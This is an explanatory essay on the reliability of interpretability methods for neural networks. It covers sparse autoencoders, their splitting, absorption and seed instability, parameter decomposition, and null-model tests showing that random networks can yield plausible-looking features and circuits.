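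The paper's bolder hypothesis was that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, a method that rebuilds activations from sparse combinations of directions might recover the neurons of the simulated network.

### What the first sparse autoencoders found

Two groups tried this with SAEs in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained them on small language models, and the latents scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than either neurons or directions from older statistical methods. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their thousands of latents included ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. People who rated samples of both found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons.

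The move from neurons to directions led to something new, which counts in its favour. But the prediction was not very risky, because nobody had said beforehand what share of the latents should be interpretable or how accurately they should reconstruct the activations. A plausible label is also weak evidence that a network uses a feature, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights produce latents with plausible labels too.

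### Splitting, absorption and missing information

Bricken and colleagues also found the first anomaly, called feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, while a larger one had three, including one that responded mainly to digits within base64. If the latents were the neurons of some larger network, we would expect a big enough dictionary to find them all and even larger ones to find no more, but the latents kept splitting as the dictionaries grew.

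One response was to treat dictionary size like the magnification of a microscope, with larger dictionaries showing finer detail. This view is compatible with any amount of splitting, so it predicts very little. In 2025 Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues showed that the problem was worse by training a second SAE on the latents of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so a large dictionary does not consist of basic units. Small dictionaries were also incomplete, because they missed some features that larger ones contained.

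Feature absorption is a related problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by David Chanin and colleagues. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent should fire on "lion" but sometimes doesn't, because the "lion" latent already encodes the first letter.

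The SAE's training objective explains this well. Suppose the activations for "lion" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with L and one for lions. An SAE that uses a separate latent for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If the lion latent instead points along the diagonal between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activations alone at a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, which lowers the penalty. But anyone who used the starts-with-L latent to find words starting with L would then miss "lion".

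This explanation implies that absorption should appear wherever one feature entails another, and Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in toy models with hierarchical features. It also suggests a repair. In 2025 Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first group of latents must reconstruct the activations alone, then the first and second groups together, and so on. If a general latent in the first group fails to fire where it should, a specific latent in a later group can no longer make up for it in the first group's reconstruction. The new SAEs showed less absorption and splitting but reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately. This is one of the most convincing repairs to SAEs because the researchers identified the cause of the failure and then removed it.

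SAEs also lose information. Part of the loss comes from the penalty itself. For one feature of true strength *a*, training chooses the latent's strength *z* to minimise

(*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*

which gives *z* = *a* − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates every feature by the same amount, a bias that researchers call shrinkage. TopK SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest latents on each token (a word or piece of a word).

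That fix made another anomaly worse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several types of SAE on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. They retrained each type with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights, and checked which latents reappeared:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of other runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% |
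|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the older design, but far fewer of its latents were reproducible. HierarchicalTopK, which uses a nested objective similar to that of Matryoshka SAEs, was slightly less accurate than TopK but recovered much of the lost reproducibility. Its designers wanted a single SAE that works at several levels of sparsity, so this improvement was a small, unplanned benefit of nesting.

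Even the better SAEs leave a lot out. OpenAI researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE that had 16 million latents. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-4 did after only 10% of its training compute. The usual remedy is a larger dictionary, which does reduce the error. But in 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly have high error on the same passages as small ones, which suggests that a small dictionary isn't the only cause. The remedy is hard to test unless its supporters say how large a dictionary should be before the error disappears.

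Engels and colleagues also found features that do not fit on a line. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and moving activations around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Most researchers responded by allowing features to have several dimensions. This change has implications for what happens when researchers train the same SAE twice. Without them, it could easily have been an empty redefinition, especially as nobody has a general way to tell where one such feature ends and the next begins.

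### Why two training runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Latents come out in an arbitrary order, so they matched them across each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each latent has one list of weights that detects its feature and another that writes the feature back into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if both lists gave the same pairing with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular).

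In Pythia-160M, a small language model, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared about 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

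Many latents without a counterpart had poor explanations, but some had very good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a single SAE probably misses many features that people could understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model uses.

Multidimensional features offer a less pessimistic explanation. Suppose a feature occupies a plane, like the circle of weekdays. One SAE covers the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a second uses latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs across the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. By this measure the SAEs share no features, although they have found the same plane.

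Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 features in unrelated directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. If the explanation was right, SAEs should recover the 80 individually but find only the plane containing the other 20. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

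They designed this test after finding a similar pattern in 96 TopK SAEs they had trained on GPT-2. In those SAEs, the unstable latents, which rarely reappeared across runs, were concentrated in a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and that part matched closely from run to run. The unstable latents also mattered less to the SAE's accuracy, which fell much further when the researchers removed some stable latents than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

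Among the repairs to SAEs, this is the best example of a progressive change. Researchers had broadened the definition of a feature because of circles, and the broader definition helped explain a different anomaly, unstable latents, in a way experiments could check. Some of the problem remains unsolved. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may also produce unstable latents, and with TopK, about 8% of latents stayed unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens. Their test is also more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only one of the two lists of weights, which partly explains why their figures look better. If overlap keeps falling as dictionaries grow, the SAEs trained on the largest models may be the least reproducible.

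A different fix failed when others checked it. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which build every direction as a weighted average of representative data points, and reported that separate runs agreed much better. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that all the runs had started from the same dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave each run a different random start, the average distance between dictionaries fell to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, which means the archetypal runs agreed less.

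The same two researchers proposed their own remedy in *Aligned Training* (2026). The method ties the weights that detect a feature to the weights that write it back, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge. They report better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Outside groups should check this result as carefully as Brzozowski and Chung checked the archetypal version.

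### Is the field in crisis?

Lee Sharkey, who leads work on parameter decomposition at Goodfire, fits these events into a Kuhnian history in the 2025 blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He argues that interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, including the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread across many neurons. He calls the smaller paradigms within this one "waves".

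The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine learning researchers doubted that neural networks contained any interesting structure, so finding some was a contribution in itself. The wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. Superposition and SAEs resolved it and began the second wave in 2022. By 2025 Sharkey saw another crisis, caused by splitting, absorption, multidimensional features, mixed results in practical applications, and the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. In his view, the final trigger was a disappointing report on SAEs from Google DeepMind.

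The first rescue looks better because interpretability researchers borrowed an explanation that already had some support from the study of brains, rather than inventing superposition just to save the feature hypothesis. Neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses by the late 1990s, and had used sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, since 1996.

Sharkey calls his account "vague and handwavy", and many researchers would say the field has no paradigm that could be in crisis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* states that no unified scientific framework explains how neural networks learn. Barez and colleagues divide interpretability into six research orientations with different goals and assumptions. The lack of a settled definition of a feature also supports this view. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property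 that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted this was slightly circular. If researchers disagree about what a feature is, they will also disagree about which results are anomalies.

Sharkey accepts that interpretability may well be pre-paradigmatic if we see it as a branch of machine learning rather than neuroscience. The label affects how much patience seems reasonable, because people expect less from a young field than from one whose methods are running into trouble. Either way, researchers need to know whether the field's changes have led to successful predictions.

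In 2023 the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and colleagues used Lakatos's ideas to assess a whole research programme, which they called neuroconnectionism, that uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had pointed out that particular networks behave unlike people. Many image classifiers, for example, rely on texture where people rely on shape. Doerig and colleagues replied that one network's failure could not settle whether the approach was worthwhile. They took the programme's core to be the use of neural networks as a language for stating testable theories about the brain, and treated particular architectures and training data as replaceable. They judged the programme progressive because its responses to such failures kept producing new insights.

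By this reasoning, the disagreement between seeds counts much more against SAEs than against interpretability in general. But a research programme can also score well on measures that don't test its core. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks may predict brain recordings well for reasons that have little to do with how brains work, and that the same networks fail many controlled experiments from psychology. Interpretability researchers face this problem when they judge SAEs by reconstruction error and plausible labels, because an SAE can do well on both without finding the features that a network uses.

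### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations. He thinks mechanisms are more fundamental than features, and he defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

The version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026 writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

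*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to activations along its direction *v* and writes its output along *u*. A second network estimates how important each piece is for a given input. Training encourages this network to mark as few pieces as possible as important. It also requires the model's output to stay almost the same when an adversary wholly or partly removes any combination of the other pieces.

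Sharkey predicted in 2025 that parameter decomposition could probably avoid splitting and absorption. He argued that a dictionary of latents can grow forever, but pieces that must add up to the original weights can be divided only so finely. Bushnaq and colleagues, who include Sharkey, tested the prediction about splitting by varying the number of available pieces eightfold. The number the method used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a layer's computation, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

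The researchers also looked for direct signs of splitting. Of the roughly 4,000 latents in one transcoder, 57% matched more than one latent in a version with about 32,000. For parameter decomposition, only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest version matched more than one piece in the largest.

The prediction came true, but Sharkey's reason for it was incomplete. The 2026 paper describes a useless decomposition that has a separate piece for every training example, plus one last piece that makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition is just a giant lookup table, and the removal requirement rules it out. If someone splits a mechanism into many narrow pieces and marks only one as important, the adversary can leave the others switched on, and the output is then too large and in the wrong direction. The training objective therefore penalizes splitting quite directly, which makes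 the result less surprising.

Parameter decomposition also gives different results with different seeds. For each piece in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar piece in another run and averaged the cosine similarities. The results were 0.48 for the directions that pieces write to and 0.52 for the directions they respond to, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders with their usual training objective scored 0.81 if they worked on one layer and 0.61 if they worked across layers. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output, as parameter decomposition is, scored only 0.44 and 0.35, so the objective may explain much of the difference between parameter decomposition and ordinary transcoders.

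Bushnaq and colleagues respond that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. They may be right, since networks often contain a lot of redundancy. But this response could explain away any amount of disagreement between decompositions unless someone also predicts what they should have in common, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for SAEs.

It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on single weight matrices from three models. They gave an AI judge four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The judge succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2, but only 20% and 22% for the much larger Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. With their own method, which ties each piece of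 the weights to a feature in the activations, the scores were 68%, 62% and 57%.

Cao and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, and Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method to decompose all of a model's matrices together. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on their own small model, they found that its pieces were about as interpretable as the latents of ordinary transcoders, once they ignored very low importance values. But Cao and colleagues tried similar cut-offs on the larger models and still got results close to chance. If others find the same, the most successful kind of parameter decomposition may be one that brings back the activation features that Sharkey wanted to replace.

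### Successful predictions in 2025 and 2026

The result on splitting is probably the field's clearest recent success. Sharkey published the prediction before the experiment, and an eightfold increase was plausible because transcoders behave that way. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed. However, they developed the method, and those models are all far smaller than a modern chatbot.

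The synthetic test of unstable latents is also strong evidence, because it could easily have failed. It shows that overlapping features can cause disagreement between seeds, and the measurements on GPT-2 suggest that they often do. Brzozowski and Chung suspected that archetypal SAEs agreed because they shared a starting point. When they removed the shared starting point, the advantage disappeared. This successful prediction deserves some credit, but it concerns the field's tools and is not evidence about how language models work.

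Most other successes are predictions about the effect of changing a particular part of a model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas active between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is impressive because they predicted a specific new answer, whereas many interventions show only that a model gets worse when part of it is missing.

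Cao and colleagues applied their method to the circuit that selects which of two names should complete a sentence. The method found pieces of the weights that corresponded to the circuit's known steps, although it had not been trained on any information about the circuit. When they deleted two of these pieces, the model largely stopped attending to the repeated name at the step that normally suppresses it. Because researchers had already mapped this circuit, the experiment is a good check on the method but adds little to what we know about the model.

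Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model closes an angle bracket. Removing two pieces cut the probability of the right symbol from 55% to 5%. A circuit of 14 pieces could predict the bracket by itself, but it failed completely when an adversary partly restored the pieces that were supposed not to matter. They also successfully edited one piece by hand to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. However, they call this example cherry-picked, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect while disrupting the rest of the model less.

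Hand-picked examples like these show that a method can work, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues were unusually open about this, reporting that their methods gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

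## Interpretability methods that report structure in random networks

If a method gives satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts, researchers can often measure how frequently it would do so for a network that had learned nothing. They take a network with the same architecture, set its weights at random, run the whole method on it, and compare the scores. This random network is a null model, a system that lacks the structure they are looking for. If the method scores as well on the null model as on the trained network, its score is not evidence that it found anything the trained network learned.

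### From a dead salmon to saliency maps

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each small volume of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise, and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing the test, about ten will pass.

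The same mistake is easy to make with language models. The paper gives the example of BERT, a small language model from 2018. Even with random weights, some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these findings. Other false findings are harder to remove because a random network produces them reliably rather than by chance.

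In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found such a problem with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a classifier's answer. People liked these maps partly because they looked right. On a photograph of a bird, many of them outlined the bird. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, which the classifiers could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normal classifiers.

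Plain gradients, which measure how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. So did a related method called GradCAM. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any trained network. A doctor using such a map to learn why a classifier had flagged an X-ray would mostly have seen the outlines in the X-ray.

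Some methods fell in between. The map from integrated gradients still showed a recognizable bird after several layers had been randomized, but it no longer agreed with the original about which pixels counted for or against the answer, a difference that anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

A null test can also wrongly fail a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. If an image contains only one object, a map that outlines the object will look right for almost any network. The researchers made images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the object that each network needed, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

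### How to run the test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal procedure:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
3. Make *B* copies of the network with random weights.
4. Run the whole method again on each copy, including any training of probes or SAEs.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

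*p* = (1 + number of such copies) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 4%. Without the added 1, a researcher who tried only a few copies could report a *p* of zero. Twenty copies are enough to get *p* below the usual threshold of 5% if none of them match.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, each with 100 randomised copies:

| What the probe detects | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
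|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Much better | The final layers are clearly better |

A random network does well here because it still receives the words. "Terrible" enters as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers scramble that list without erasing it, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. For the place names, the researchers kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after all the random layers still explained about 38%. Only an improvement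 beyond this can come from what the trained layers compute.

The choice of null model depends on the claim. If researchers claim that the model learned something in training, they should randomise every weight. If they claim that the later layers compute something, they should randomise every weight except the embeddings, as in the example with places. They can also shuffle the labels to check whether the probe is memorising its training examples.

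### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAEs in this way. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What differs from the normal model |
|---|---|
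| Trained | Nothing |
| Random | Noise with the same mean and variance replaces the weights in each matrix |
| Random except embeddings | The same, but the model keeps its trained input and output embeddings |
| Untrained | The weights are those from before the first training step |
| Control | The weights are normal, but every occurrence of a word enters as fresh noise |

They trained TopK SAEs on each version and picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. A language model read passages that activated each latent and wrote a label for it. The model then read more passages with some words marked, and used the label to judge whether the latent was really active on those words. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

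On the largest Pythia model, the label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. Reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar for the two versions. The label scores differed more on the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The score therefore worked worst on the largest model, which is the most similar to the models people want to understand.

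Many of the latents are easy to label but don't suggest that the network has combined words into a concept. In an untrained model, one latent responded to the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, student essays or vehicle documents. Its label, which described how people use the word, was accurate and would have helped a judge predict where the latent was active. In the trained model, a middle-layer latent responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of public bodies that promote economic growth. This latent is also easy to label, but it does suggest that the network has combined words into a concept.

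Random layers preserve features of the text for a mathematical reason. Suppose the input *x* is a sparse combination *z* of some directions *D*, so that *x* = *Dz*. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions change from *D* to *WD*, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an SAE can recover features that were already in the input. Real networks also apply operations such as ReLU, which break this exact relation. Heap and colleagues nevertheless found in small simulations that random layers may preserve the sparsity or even increase it. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

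The best defence of SAEs against this result is that the SAE reported structure in a random network because the structure was there. The researchers themselves say that it might be interpreting a simple computation correctly. If so, a high score still tells us little about what the network learned. The problem may also be worse for language than for other data. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that words already divide language into rare, meaningful pieces, whereas no single piece of the chess input stands for a useful concept such as a fork.

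### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They froze either the SAE's encoder (the weights that detect each latent's feature) or its decoder (the weights that write it back) at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

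Their main figures compare normal SAEs with these baselines on four common measures:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (accuracy of predictions from labels) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing (accuracy when detecting concepts from single latents) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing (changing one fact without disturbing others) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

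Guessing would score 0.5 for interpretability, so the trained SAE gains 0.40 over guessing and the baseline gains 0.37, more than 90% as much.

But most of these near-ties come from the soft-frozen version, which is only loosely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, like the one these SAEs decompose in Gemma, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So each latent can learn a great deal within the limit, which doesn't constrain its encoder at all.

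The fully frozen versions did worse. In one comparison, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, while the trained SAE explained 85%. They scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with more than 0.7 for the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Training clearly helps on these measures. Probing was the least informative measure, and with one type of SAE, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

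They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and configured the SAEs with the correct number of features and sparsity. In the easier version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of these types recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

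In the more realistic version, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on fewer than one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These common features make up a much larger share of activity than of the feature count. Given the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. But someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for planning a cyberattack, could not tell from the reconstruction score that it was missing.

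Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. That reading is fair, and the synthetic experiment even gives a reason to prefer one SAE design, although that design's latents were the least reproducible across seeds on GPT-2.

### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Other methods start with a proposed algorithm and look for it in the activations. Suppose a network calculates (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and researchers think it stores *a* + *b* along the way. They run the network on (1 + 2) × 4 and on (3 + 5) × 2, then copy the supposed sum from the second run into the first. If they are right, the network will now answer 8 × 4 = 32. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. If every swap does, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

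The sum may be spread over many neurons, so researchers need an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They usually use only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can then map any network perfectly onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

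The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations therefore identify the input, and a flexible enough map can look up what *a* + *b* would be for that input even if the network never adds anything. The proof also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. The map can therefore turn every swap into activations that lead to the predicted answer, in effect doing the calculation that researchers attribute to the network.

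In experiments, the problem extended to networks that cannot do the task. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights when the task was to complete sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the keys. They also found good maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do this task either. On a different task, checking whether pairs of objects are equal, they got above 80% with randomly initialised networks.

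As a Pythia model learned, however, simpler maps became enough for perfect accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, though it would be natural to report both. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss features such as the circle of weekdays, but if they allow every map, success is uninformative.

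### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another random seed or dataset, or it comes from running many tests without a correction, as with the salmon.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A single straight direction, for example, is a poor description of a circle.
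- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers take a successful probe, for example, as evidence that the network computes what the probe detects.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and makes a good case. Researchers can reduce estimation error with larger samples and standard corrections, detect misspecification from a poor fit, and expose many mismatches between measurement and claim with null models. But if two explanations predict the same result on every test researchers run, more data from those tests cannot distinguish them. A method may then return one or the other depending on an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

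A tiny example from the paper shows how this can happen. A network receives *X*, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. They can also force one unit to a chosen value:

| Explanation | Output when *X* is 0 or 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
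|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits score perfectly on the usual test, and preferring the smallest leaves A and B tied. Forcing the units one at a time rules out every circuit except the one with both. Redundancy causes the ambiguity here, so the solution is to use a wider range of interventions. When researchers only predict outputs or labels, as with probes, the paper recommends restricting which explanations count.

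Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common the problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit averaged about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then began with just two candidate algorithms instead of circuits and found 159 ways of locating them in the network, all with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

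The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

Some of this variety is harmless. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in what the last gate would do with a combination of inputs that never reaches it. But the 85 circuits involve different parts of the network. They all compute XOR, which most random networks don't, so a null test wouldn't narrow them down.

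Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results, and don't have to choose between them. Similarly, one good explanation may be enough to predict a model's behaviour but not to remove a dangerous ability. In the example with two units, an engineer who accepted the circuit containing only A could delete A and find that the network worked exactly as before.

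These are toy networks, and a language model has to fit far more tasks into its weights, which might leave less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues reply that this claim needs evidence. They found 3,209 working circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

### Tests that random networks fail

Christopher Potts, who helped develop a popular method for learning linear alignment maps, says his group has compared its results with those from random networks since its earliest work on the method. In his view, the best safeguard is to test a map on cases unlike those used to find it, because the structure that such methods find in random networks does not generalise meaningfully. He acknowledges that researchers cannot run this test if they have used every relevant example to find the map.

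He also thinks that generalisation tests alone cannot overcome the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. This seems slightly too pessimistic. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists for all cases together, but not that a map learned from half of them could work on the rest. A map that amounts to a lookup table should fail on cases not in the table. Much depends on how different the new cases are, and researchers have no agreed standard for that.

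Finer measures can also help distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent, which measures how widely its activity is spread over different words. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many words and still matched their labels well. The control with fresh noise had the highest entropy of all, so the measure is crude and useful only together with the label score.

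*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The paper's own scores, which include measures of how well latents match annotated concepts, fell sharply when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAE. But the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, an existing measure. The results are encouraging for the new scores, but the untrained SAE still received activations from a trained CLIP. The comparison therefore shows that training the SAE matters, but is weaker evidence about whether the scores could detect what CLIP had learned.

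### Which assumption the results damage

The results mainly undermine the assumption that current tools find a network's features, especially the scores people cite to support it. Language models seem to have their own version of Meehl's crud factor, because even random ones yield sparse, easily labelled latents. An interpretability score of 0.90 therefore counts as passing a risky test, and so as strong support for SAEs, only if the null model scores much lower.

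Researchers have cited the success of SAEs as evidence for the assumption that networks consist of linear features and circuits, but that evidence is weaker if SAEs also succeed on random networks. However, Sutter's theorem makes the assumption harder to give up, since researchers who drop linearity need some other limit on what counts as a representation. If Méloux and colleagues are right about larger models, the circuit that researchers find for a behaviour may often be one of many.

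Experiments that predict a specific effect are less vulnerable to this problem. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California in a model's internal representations, the model answered "Sacramento", though they had not trained the swap to produce that answer. A random network could not have completed even the original sentence.

None of these experiments shows that trained networks lack a short description, or that people couldn't understand one. If a method gives the same result on trained and random networks, that result can't establish whether the trained network has structure. Trusting the method when it seems to show that a capable model contains no structure would be as wrong as trusting it when it reports structure.

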